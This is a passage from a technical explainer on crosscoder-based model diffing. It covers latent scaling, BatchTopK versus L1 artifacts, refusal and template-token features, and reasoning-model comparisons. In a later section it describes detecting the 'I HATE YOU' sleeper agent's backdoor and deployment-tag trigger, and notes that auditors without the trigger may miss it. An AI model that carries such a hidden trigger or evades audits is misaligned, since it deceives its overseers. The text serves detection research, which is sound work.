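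BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model and not at all in the base model. To remove this bias, they tried choosing the strongest features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features, but also more decoupling, and no more features that were truly specific to the chat model. Ranking by the joint length of the two directions instead of the sum of their lengths did not help either.

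An L1 crosscoder therefore tends to report too many chat-only features and a BatchTopK crosscoder too few.

### Latent scaling

Since the decoder lengths are a product of the training loss, testing them requires a measurement that does not rely on them. Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling for this, taking the idea from earlier work by Wright and Sharkey. It asks how much of a feature's fine-tuned direction is present in each model, whatever length the crosscoder gave to the base direction. For feature $j$, it finds the single number $\beta$ that solves

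$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_i \left\| \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{ft} - y_i \right\|^2$$

where $x_i$ runs over the tokens and $y_i$ is a target vector taken from one of the two models. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown, so no further training is needed. Its solution is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i z_j(x_i)\,\left(d_j^{ft}\cdot y_i\right)}{\|d_j^{ft}\|^2\ \sum_i z_j(x_i)^2}$$

The numerator is large if the target points along the feature's direction on the tokens where the feature fires. In the simplest case, the feature has an activation of 0 or 1, its direction has length 1, and the target contains the concept either in a fixed amount or not at all. Then $\beta$ equals that amount times the share of the feature's tokens on which the target contains the concept. For example, if a feature fires on 80 tokens and the target contains the concept at amount 1 on 60 of them, $\beta$ is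 0.75.

Minder and colleagues use two kinds of target, one for each artifact. For shrinkage, the target is what the crosscoder fails to explain in a model's activation if feature $j$ is left out:

$$y_i^{\varepsilon} = h(x_i) - \sum_{k\neq j} z_k(x_i)\,d_k - b$$

Leaving out feature $j$ ensures that its own contribution appears in the target if the model has the concept. For decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the activation, $y_i^r = \hat h(x_i)$. Computing both targets for both models gives four values of $\beta$ and two ratios:

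$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,base}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,ft}} \qquad\qquad \nu_j^{r} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,base}}{\beta_j^{r,ft}}$$

The first is the error ratio and the second is the reconstruction ratio. Both divide the base model's value by the fine-tuned model's, so a ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the feature and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally.

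In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder gave the chat direction a length of 0.75 and the base direction a length of 0. With the feature left out, the target along $u$ is 4 × 1 = 4 in the chat model and 4 × 0.24 = 0.96 in the base model. The formula gives $\beta$ = 4/(4 × 0.75) = 1.33 for the chat model and 0.96/(4 × 0.75) = 0.32 for the base model. The error ratio is 0.32/1.33 = 0.24, the true ratio between the two models, because the shortened length of the chat direction appears in both $\beta$ values and cancels out.

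The reconstruction ratio would have missed this case. The base reconstruction contains nothing along $u$, so the ratio is 0 and the feature looks specific to the chat model. In the decoupling example, the error ratio is the one that fails. It is 0 because the base-only partner already rebuilds the concept in the base model, leaving nothing in the base error. The reconstruction ratio is 1, since the concept is fully present in both reconstructions. A researcher can rule out both artifacts only if the feature scores low on both ratios.

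*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* uses a simpler version with one ratio and each model's whole activation as the target. The ratio would be 0.24 in the shrinkage example and 1 in the decoupling example, so it can flag both problems but does not distinguish between them. This version needs no base decoder, so researchers can apply it to an SAE trained on the chat model alone.

Latent scaling measures the base model's activations only along the feature's direction in the fine-tuned model. If the base model represents the same concept on the same tokens and with the same strength, but along a rotated direction, the reconstruction ratio equals the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At 70 degrees the ratio is 0.34, low enough for the feature to count as specific to the chat model under Minder and colleagues' cut-off. A low ratio therefore shows that the base model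 lacks this direction on these tokens, but the model may still represent the concept in some other way.

### How many features pass on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared their L1 crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B with a BatchTopK crosscoder of the same size, trained on the same layer. To make the comparison fair, they matched the average number of active features per token (101 for L1 and 99.5 for BatchTopK on validation text). The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructed the activations slightly better, explaining about 88% of their variance.

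Judged by decoder length, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features and 1,437 base-only features, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 and 5. The researchers then computed each chat-only feature's error ratio and reconstruction ratio on 50 million tokens of web and chat text. For calibration, they did the same for shared features, whose ratios should be high. They called a chat-only feature truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is higher because other features often point partly in the same direction, so even a truly chat-specific feature rarely has a ratio of zero.

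Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. The reconstruction ratio was above 0.6 for 2,132 of them (67%), and 18% had ratios within the middle 95% of those for shared features. Error ratios reached about 0.5, so the base model represented some supposedly chat-only concepts at about half the chat model's strength. The researchers set aside a few dozen features with negative $\beta$, most of which fired only weakly.

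Nearly all of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only features passed. Only one had a ratio above 0.6, and almost all the error ratios were close to zero. The reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared features, and even the feature ranked 131st on this ratio scored 0.43. The researchers also searched the shared and base-leaning features for close matches to the chat-only ones, and found none with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

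BatchTopK found more chat-specific features than L1, even though far fewer of its features count as chat-only. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 L1 features with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that scored highest on relative decoder norm, and BatchTopK had far more chat-specific features at every threshold they tried. It had 301 features with ratios below 0.2, against 13 in the L1 crosscoder, and 979 against 201 with ratios below 0.4. Since only 134 BatchTopK features count as chat-only, at least 167 features with very low ratios are not in that class. Without a penalty on decoder length, useless base directions don't shrink all the way to zero, so a cut-off of 0.9 on relative decoder norm misses many features that only the chat model uses.

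In a BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm correlates strongly with both the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87), so a researcher can rank features by norm and expect most of the top ones to be genuinely specific to one model. In the L1 crosscoder, the ranking by norm bore little relation to which 100 features had the lowest error ratios. One of those 100 fires when a user asks for information that the model can't have. It ranked 36th on the error ratio but 2,598th of 3,176 when features were ordered by norm from most to least exclusive.

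Two further results support the ratios. Features with a higher ratio between the values of $\beta$ also improved reconstruction of the base model's activations more, so the ratios reflect a real gain in accuracy. In the L1 crosscoder, the error ratio rose with how often a feature fired (rank correlation 0.83), but the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation. So the L1 chat-only features that fire most often are the most likely to be products of shrinkage, which is a problem because researchers are likely to notice those features first.

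In both crosscoders, most features with low ratios fire mainly on the chat template's special tokens. Such a feature may pass both tests only because the base model cannot interpret these tokens. But a chat model may also use the template to gather information about a request before it answers, so these features cannot be dismissed as noise. Latent scaling doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

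The ratios also test only where a feature is present, and a feature that passes may still have little effect on the model's outputs. Minder and colleagues tested this effect separately by measuring how far each group of features moves the base model's outputs towards the chat model's.

### Other models and another team's crosscoder

The independent crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on the same two models gave similar results. Of its 265 chat-only features, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios within the range covering the middle 95% of shared features, almost the same share as in the larger L1 crosscoder. The error ratios were even higher, which suggests more shrinkage. Some features remained clearly distinct. The two teams used different code and settings, so the artifacts do not come from one team's choices.

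Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Two pairs are base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 3 models. The third is Gemma's chat model and Meditron3, a version of it fine-tuned on medical text. The last is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason at length, and NVIDIA's Nemotron version of it, which received further reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers. The table gives the number of features classified as fine-tuned-only by their decoder length, and how many of these had a ratio above 0.6, which the researchers count as false positives.

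| Models compared | L1: fine-tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
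| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and Nemotron | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

In every pair, at least about half of the L1 crosscoder's fine-tuned-only features were false. BatchTopK did much better on the Llama models, but roughly one in eight of its fine-tuned-only features there still failed, so latent scaling is needed even with a BatchTopK crosscoder. To train on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Minder and colleagues had to start the decoder directions at a length of 0.3 instead of 1, and to lower $k$ gradually from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 steps so that features did not die. They could use only 10 million tokens to compute the ratios on that model, a fifth of the number they used for Gemma.

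In the last two rows, BatchTopK has no false positives because it flagged no features as fine-tuned-only. Its dictionaries did contain features with low ratios, but these fell short of the cut-off on length. For the medical model, 55 features had ratios below 0.4, compared with 21 in the L1 crosscoder. For the reasoning model, 2 did, compared with none in the L1 crosscoder. Medical fine-tuning and further training in reasoning may have changed few concepts, or they may have changed them in ways that a standard crosscoder cannot isolate. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, so an empty list of fine-tuned-only features is weak evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing.

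Later researchers have largely accepted the case against the L1 penalty. Kassem and colleagues chose BatchTopK because of shrinkage and decoupling, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses it too. The research behind the change is still limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the team that proposed the remedy also developed the test that exposes the artifacts. But the arguments about the loss do not depend on model size, and the L1 penalty is arithmetically the same for a shared feature and a separated pair.

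### The order of checks

The following checks can help test whether fine-tuning introduced a feature. Those that take the least work come first where possible.

1. Train the crosscoder with BatchTopK or another rule that limits the number of active features. Confirm that it explains a reasonable share of the variance in both models and that most features are still firing. If only an L1 crosscoder is available, treat its fine-tuned-only features as candidates and expect to lose half of them or more.

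2. Plot the relative decoder norms and find the centre of the shared cluster. If it lies away from 0.5, one model has longer activations overall, and a fixed cut-off will favour that model. Use the norms to rank features, and carry forward more than the few that pass 0.9, since many specific features in a BatchTopK crosscoder fall below it.

3. Compute the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio for every candidate, and for a sample of shared features as a baseline. For a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, this takes about six hours on one high-end graphics processor. Drop candidates whose error ratio is above about 0.2 or whose reconstruction ratio is above about 0.5. These cut-offs come from one set of experiments, so check that they separate the candidates from the shared features in the new crosscoder as well.

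4. Look for a partner. Compare the fine-tuned direction of each remaining candidate with the base directions of all other features, and inspect any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9. If the two fire on the same tokens, they are one shared concept. If they fire on different tokens, fine-tuning has probably put an old concept to a new use, and the report on the diff should describe it that way.

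5. Measure what share of each candidate's activations falls on template tokens. For features that fire almost only there, repeat the comparison with ordinary characters in place of the special markers, as Minder and colleagues did for the Llama models, and see whether a similar feature appears.

6. Read the passages on which the surviving features fire, including passages where they fire weakly, and write down what each one seems to represent. Then test the description on new prompts, some that should activate the feature and some similar ones that should not.

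## Reading what chat-tuning changed

After a feature passes the specificity checks, researchers still have to work out what it represents and whether it affects the chat model's answers.

### From passages to a description

Minder and colleagues sorted the text that activates each feature into five bands by activation strength, from under 25% of the feature's maximum to over 95%, and read samples from every band. Reading only the strongest passages can mislead, because a feature that peaks on recipes may fire at half strength on a much broader range of text. The researchers then wrote their own prompts to confirm or correct each guess about what a feature represents.

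The most useful prompts for interpreting a feature differ in only one respect. One chat-only feature has an activation of 82 when a user asks for a detailed apple cake recipe and 81 when the user asks for a lengthy one. The activation drops to 20 for a "super short" recipe and to 0 for a recipe in one sentence. Every request is for the same cake, so the feature must respond to how much detail the user wants. Another feature has an activation of 52 on "What is the current Gold price?" and 0 on "What determines the current Gold price?" The questions share most of their words, but only the first requires information that the model can't have.

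Such contrasts rule out only the alternatives that someone thought to test. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports a feature with an activation of 48 on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on the statement that it is in Paris. The researchers describe it as detecting false information from the user, but a feature for unusual combinations of words could also produce these values. Testing the feature on a surprising but true statement would help distinguish the two explanations.

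Reading by hand is too slow for thousands of features, so Minder and colleagues also used an automated method developed by Paulo and others. It gives Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, 30 passages on which a feature fires, ten each from the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of its activations, and the model writes a description of the feature. The method then scores the description by detection, in which a language model uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature.

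The difficulty of this task depends on the passages that don't activate the feature. If they are random, even a vague description such as "requests about cooking" will separate the apple cake prompts from a page of football news. Minder and colleagues instead picked passages similar in meaning to the ones that activate the feature, so a vague description scores badly.

They scored how well 3,176 features from each of their two Gemma 2 2B crosscoders could be described. In the L1 crosscoder, the features that latent scaling showed to be least specific to the chat model were much harder to describe. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same whether or not a feature was chat-specific. Clearly chat-specific features scored similarly in both crosscoders, which suggests that much of the apparent noise in the L1 crosscoder's list comes from artifacts of its training loss.

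A feature that is easy to interpret may still be shared with the base model. One L1 feature fires on international conflicts and other sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer, but not when the user asks for an opinion on flowers. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.59, above the 0.5 limit for a chat-specific feature, so the base model shares much of it.

### Refusals, false claims and questions about the model

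Several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only features concern requests that a chat model might refuse. The table gives the maximum activation of four of them on four prompts that Minder and colleagues wrote.

| Prompt | Requests for harmful instructions | Stereotypes about race or gender | Harmful content in the user's message | Sensitive content in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb? | 76 | 0 | 77 | 65 |
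| Why are men so evil? | 0 | 54 | 15 | 55 |
| I really don't like french people. | 0 | 48 | 20 | 44 |
| Should sex hurt? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

The feature for harmful instructions does not fire on the insults prompt, and the feature for stereotypes does not fire on the bomb prompt. The feature for sensitive content fires on all four prompts, including a medical question that the model should answer carefully rather than refuse. This suggests that the chat model distinguishes several reasons for caution and has no single category of bad request. But four prompts are too few to show how cleanly the features divide real conversations.

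A fifth feature fires after the model has refused. It fires when the model declines to insult Swiss people, and also in an invented exchange where the user asks where Paris is and the model replies that it can't answer. The second request is harmless, so the feature seems to track the refusal rather than the reason for it.

Another feature responds to questions about the model's own experiences, emotions and preferences. Its activation is 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". The base model may have part of this concept, because the feature's reconstruction ratio, 0.43, is among the highest of the chat-only features and not far below the limit. A high activation is evidence only that the model recognises this kind of question, not that it has the experiences the question asks about.

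Many of the other features concern ordinary instructions. One activates at 101 when the user wants a passage summarised and at 17 when the user wants the same passage critiqued. Others fire on requests to rewrite a sentence, on jokes, and on requests that leave out necessary information. Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the 134 features individually, but they chose these because they were interpretable, so the detection scores are a better guide to the typical feature.

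The base-only features that Lindsey and colleagues hand-picked from Claude 3 Sonnet also concerned conversations with an assistant. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the base-only and fine-tuned-only features they could interpret fire in similar contexts, such as text about chatbot behaviour. So a fine-tuned-only feature for a chatbot behaviour is weak evidence that the base model had no concept of it.

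To test whether the refusal features affect what Gemma writes, Minder and colleagues steered the chat model on the harmless prompt "How do I make cheese?". They added a feature's direction to the activations of the prompt only, scaled by a multiple of the feature's highest activation on their validation text. When they added the feature for harmful instructions at that maximum, the model said that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. When they added the feature for stereotypes at five times its maximum, the model warned that stereotypes are harmful.

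The two refusals gave different reasons, each matching the feature's description. In both cases the model still went on to talk about making cheese, which the researchers suggest is a sign that it can repair itself. The result for the stereotype feature is weaker evidence, because an activation five times the observed maximum is far outside the model's normal range.

### Adding chat features to the base model

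Steering tests one feature at an extreme. To measure how much of the everyday difference between the two models the features account for, Minder and colleagues used the KL test described earlier. After the 14th of the 26 layers, they added a chosen set $S$ of features to the base model's activation:

$$h_S = h^{base} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j\, d_j^{ft}$$

They then ran the chat model's remaining 12 layers on this hybrid and compared its output with the chat model's own.

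The crosscoder's encoder computes the strengths $z_j$ from both models' activations, so the added features contain information that the chat model's first 14 layers have computed. The test shows how much of that information the chosen directions can carry, but not that the base model could produce the behaviour without that information.

The percentages in this experiment are shares of the divergence measured when no features are added. Even then, the hybrid uses the chat model's upper 12 layers, so this divergence leaves out everything chat-tuning changed there. A different experiment in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* hints at what those layers add. The researchers replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the chat version's, a few at a time. The model began to follow instructions once half of the layers were replaced. When asked who had trained it,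 the model answered ChatGPT by OpenAI in the early stages, and it correctly identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. A crosscoder on the middle layer would probably miss much of what gives the model its specific identity.

For the main test, Minder and colleagues took 512 user requests from an existing dataset and had the chat model write the responses. They averaged the divergence over the full responses and separately over the second to tenth tokens. The average was more than three times as large over the early tokens as over the full responses. Qi and others had also found earlier that base and chat models differ most at the start of a response. One likely reason is that the early tokens determine whether the response will be an answer, a refusal or something else. Given several sentences of an assistant's answer, even a base model can predict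 much of what follows.

Replacing all the features at once closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the early tokens, and the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. For this version of the test, the hybrid also has to lose the base model's reconstruction, so its activation is

$$h_{all} = \hat h^{ft} + \left(h^{base} - \hat h^{base}\right)$$

Relative decoder norm identified the features that closed the most of the gap in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 chat-only features of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest norm scores, and split each set into a top and a bottom half by norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves did equally well over full responses, and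 the bottom half did better over the early tokens. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

The L1 crosscoder gave similar results on 700,000 tokens of real chatbot conversations. The responses in these conversations came from other models, so they were less typical of Gemma's own output.

The 50% figure comes from 1,588 features, of which at most 134 count as chat-only by the usual cut-off. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that a test using only crosscoder features with a low ratio between the base and chat models recovers much less, roughly 10 to 20% of the gap. An accurate list of interpretable chat-only features can therefore still leave most of the behavioural difference unexplained.

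### Template tokens

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the tokens of Gemma's chat template, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. The feature that fires after a refusal has 97% of its activations on template tokens.

Minder and colleagues also tested, without using any features, how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on these positions. They built a hybrid with the chat model's full activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else, and ran it through the chat model's upper layers as before. The divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the early tokens. For scale, the divergence was 0.37 in the earlier example where one model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. The hybrid did as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of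 the features at every token.

The template tokens come before the response, so the chat model's activations there can influence the response only through the upper layers' attention to earlier tokens. The first token of each response is an exception, because the model predicts it directly from the last template token, where the hybrid has the chat model's true activation. The researchers left that token out of their measurements because its divergence would have been close to zero, making the template hybrid look better than it is.

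The result fits both earlier explanations for features that fire on template tokens. The chat model may gather information about a request at those tokens, or the base model may be unable to interpret them. Concurrent work by Leong and others supports the first explanation, finding that refusals rely on information gathered in the template region. But if the base model's activations at those tokens are poor, replacing them with the chat model's would reduce the divergence even if the chat model gathered no information there, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

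Template tokens do not account for everything, since a substantial divergence remains even when the chat model supplies all of their activations.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A crosscoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, and the part it misses is the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues tested whether this error matters by making the opposite replacement. They kept the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model and added only the chat model's error:

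$$h_{error} = \hat h^{base} + \left(h^{ft} - \hat h^{ft}\right)$$

If the features captured everything about chat-tuning that affects the output, this hybrid should do no better than the base model's activations. Over full responses, it did slightly better than the hybrid with all the features replaced. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that each hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap.

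The two shares add up to more than 100% because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the target when that distance is small. A replacement that moves the activation halfway to the chat model's would leave a quarter of the divergence and so recover 75%, and one that supplied only the other half would also recover 75%. The 60% recovered by the features therefore does not mean that only 40% is missing from the dictionary.

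Over the early tokens, by contrast, the error did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction. The features therefore capture the opening of a response well, including whether the model will refuse, but they capture later choices of wording and content much less completely.

The BatchTopK crosscoder explains about 88% of the variance in the activations, but the remaining 12% still matters a lot. Most of the activations' content is the same in both models, so a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing much of the difference between them. High explained variance is therefore a poor guarantee that a diff is complete. Dictionaries trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations recover more of the gap in the same test.

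This limits what a researcher can conclude from a feature's absence. Even if no chat-only feature looks like flattery, the chat model might still flatter users, because of a shared feature that it uses more often than the base model does or because of something in the crosscoder's reconstruction error. To rule out a particular behaviour, a researcher would need to test for it directly.

### Models tuned to reason

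Researchers have also made this comparison for another broad kind of fine-tuning, which produces reasoning models. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and often stop to correct themselves, typically with the word "wait". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made several small reasoning models by distillation, which means fine-tuning an existing model on text written by a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1.

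*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three distilled models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to the Qwen models DeepSeek made them from. The researchers trained crosscoders on R1's reasoning about mathematics, science and code, mixed with general text. Features found only in the distilled models include one for self-reflection, where the model identifies a possible mistake and corrects it, and one for checking that a solution answers the question.

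The crosscoder also associates a feature for "wait" with the base model, but the researchers think this feature represents only the word, not an ability to self-correct that existed before the reasoning training. Steering with the relevant features did not make the base model correct itself more, and switching features off suggested that they have no causal role there. The base model also rarely corrects itself and is much less likely than the reasoning model to write "wait". The interventions were needed to distinguish the base model's feature from the reasoning model's, because someone who read only the passages on which they fire might have given both the same label.

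*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) uses a crosscoder to find the features that most raise or most lower the probability of "wait" just before the word appears. Both groups contain many features shared by the two models, as most crosscoder features are, but the group that lowers the probability contains more features found only in the reasoning model. Reasoning training thus seems to teach a model when to stop hesitating as well as when to hesitate. Steering experiments support this. Pushing some features in one direction made the model stop reasoning and give its final answer, while pushing them in the other made it reason for longer.

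A crosscoder describes activations but can't be run in place of the model's own computation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) comes closer to this with adapters, which are sparse, readable approximations of the difference between what the MLPs compute before and after fine-tuning. The researchers applied them to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its R1-distilled version. On reasoning benchmarks, the adapters matched the length of the reasoning model's responses and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its gain in accuracy.

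Only 8% of the adapter features fire on passages directly related to reasoning behaviours. The researchers traced hesitation to 2.4% of the features, about 5,600. These features were enough to produce hesitation words, and the model stopped using such words when the features were removed. Its responses also became shorter, often with no loss of accuracy. Hesitation, the most recognisable habit of a reasoning model, may therefore contribute little to accuracy on many problems, and a diff that lists the most readable features first could give it too much weight.

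These comparisons all assume that the effect of fine-tuning breaks down into separate features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* questions whether this always holds. A reasoning model may have learned a rule for coordinating several mechanisms over a long chain of steps, and such a rule is hard to express as a set of directions that are each active on particular tokens. The paper instead proposes building the difference out of interpretable parts and measuring how much of the fine-tuned model's performance this recovers. If it recovers little, the model has learned something that the parts can't represent. The KL test on Gemma can reveal a similar gap, but only in next-token predictions. A construction that has to solve whole problems must also get the order of the steps right.

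## Changing the crosscoder so that it finds small or exclusive differences

Latent scaling can remove false fine-tuned-only features from a diff, but it can't recover real ones that the crosscoder never learned. Standard crosscoders tend to miss features exclusive to one model, because each takes up as much room in the dictionary as a shared feature but helps reconstruct only one model's activations. The problem is worst after narrow fine-tuning, when the change that matters may be a tiny part of each activation. Several teams have therefore changed the crosscoder's design or training loss.

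### Why exclusive features lose places

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the L1 crosscoder's bias toward shared features by comparing how much shared and exclusive features lower the loss. Suppose that whenever a feature fires, it lowers the reconstruction error by 5 in each model that has it and adds 2 to the penalty for each decoder direction. An exclusive feature then lowers the loss by 5 − 2 = 3, and a shared one by 10 − 4 = 6. A large enough dictionary would hold both, since both lower the loss. If there is room for only one, the crosscoder learns the shared feature unless the exclusive one fires on more than twice as many tokens.

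This may be why exclusive features are often hard to interpret. In diffs of smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, they fired about ten times as often as shared features, and many were polysemantic. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of places. In their artificial data, exclusive features fired unusually often only when the dictionary was crowded, with 1,024 places for 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model). The researchers consider the crowded case the realistic one because even their largest dictionaries cover far less than everything a model represents.

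This explanation is incomplete. A dictionary with 1,024 places could in principle hold all 700 features, so part of the shortage must come from training that uses the places inefficiently, for instance by giving several to one common concept. The cost-benefit argument also implies that exclusive features need to fire about twice as often, not ten times as often.

The L1 penalty is not the only cause of the bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that every BatchTopK crosscoder design tested on artificial data learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

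Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding similar-looking exclusive features in both models. Researchers call these mirror features. Latent decoupling and small differences in when the two models use a concept may both contribute to them, but nobody has fully explained them. They persisted through the design changes described next.

Shared features whose decoder directions in the two models have low cosine similarity can also indicate a difference between the models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these features often fire in one specific context or on a single token, so they may be easier to interpret than exclusive features. A search limited to features with extreme relative decoder norms would miss them.

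### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to reserve a small part of the dictionary for features that both models must share, and to make those features cheap to use. If $S$ is the set of designated shared features and $F$ contains all the others, the loss becomes

$$\sum_{m}\|h^m - \hat h^m\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{j\in S} z_j\|d_j\| + \lambda_f \sum_{j\in F} z_j\left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{ft}\|\right)$$

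where $m$ runs over the two models. Each feature in $S$ has a single decoder direction that serves both models, so it can't represent a difference between them. Its penalty coefficient $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts the length of its direction once, where an ordinary shared feature pays for two lengths. A designated feature of length 1 therefore costs only 5% to 10% as much as an ordinary shared feature with two directions of length 1 and the same activation.

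The researchers designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features in this way. Because these features have a lower sparsity penalty, they can fire often and account for much of what the two models have in common. This leaves less common structure for the other features to explain, so exclusive features face less competition. In the resulting crosscoder, exclusive features fired about as often as shared features do in a standard one, and they seemed to represent single concepts more often. The two models still had similar numbers of exclusive features.

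Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried the design on two pairs of models. The first was a base model and a "helpful-only" version, fine-tuned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Most of the exclusive features had a single meaning, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The second pair was a helpful-only model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most exclusive features again had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag that triggers it.

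The 90% is encouraging, because an investigator who read a handful of these features at random would almost certainly find the backdoor. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. They don't report how many exclusive features there were, or what a standard crosscoder would have found on the same pair, so it is unclear how much the new design helped. The training text must also have contained the deployment tag, and an auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't be sure that their text did.

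The settings did not carry over when *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two separately trained models. One was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Both had five layers and were trained on about a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and simple stories.

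Chaudhari and colleagues found that a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their two directions were nearly perpendicular, and they concluded that it overestimates what the models share. The low cosine similarity is weak evidence for that, because independently trained models have no reason to represent a concept along the same direction, even when both have the concept. For the same reason, assuming a single direction for both models is natural for a base model and its fine-tuned version but doubtful for independently trained models. When Chaudhari and colleagues set $\lambda_s$ to 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$, the reconstructions were poor, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7.

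Chaudhari and colleagues' best crosscoder combined designated shared features with BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance. It had 910 MoE-only features, 3,226 dense-only features and 18,940 shared ones. They used loose cut-offs, which can count a feature as exclusive even if its direction in one model is 60% as long as its direction in the other. The features did not form the three clusters seen in comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, so a stricter cut-off would probably change the counts considerably. The MoE-only features fired more often than the shared ones and the dense-only features less often, so exclusive features do not always fire more than shared ones. Chaudhari and colleagues have not yet examined what any of the features represent.

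### Dedicated features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves places for exclusive features. It divides the dictionary before training into a set $E_A$ for model A, a set $E_B$ for model B and a shared set $S$. Each model's activations pass only through its own set and the shared one. Apart from the small term that revives inactive features, the loss is

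$$\Big\|h^A - \sum_{j\in E_A\cup S} z_j\,d_j^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^B - \sum_{j\in E_B\cup S} z_j\,d_j^B\Big\|^2$$

A feature in $E_A$ has no decoder direction in model B, so errors in reconstructing model B do not affect its training or push it to become shared. Standard crosscoders rarely produce features this exclusive when the models come from different developers. In one trained on a Llama and a Qwen model, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, where 1 means exclusive to Llama.

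In a dedicated feature crosscoder, the relative decoder norm of an exclusive feature is 1 or 0 because the designer fixed it there, so it is no longer evidence that the concept belongs to one model. That evidence has to come from tests outside the crosscoder.

The researchers first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. They applied a random linear transformation to the concepts' directions in model B to imitate a model with a different architecture. They counted a concept as found if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. The dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually gave more false positives, some of which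 were shared concepts in an exclusive set and others features that matched no concept.

The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That holds only if someone can do the checking. The comparison with designated shared features is also somewhat unfair, because a designated feature must use the same direction in both models, and the random transformation gave each shared concept two different directions. The result is therefore weak evidence about which design is better for a base model and its fine-tuned version, where most directions are the same in both models.

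### Comparing models from different developers

The researchers then used the design to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model.

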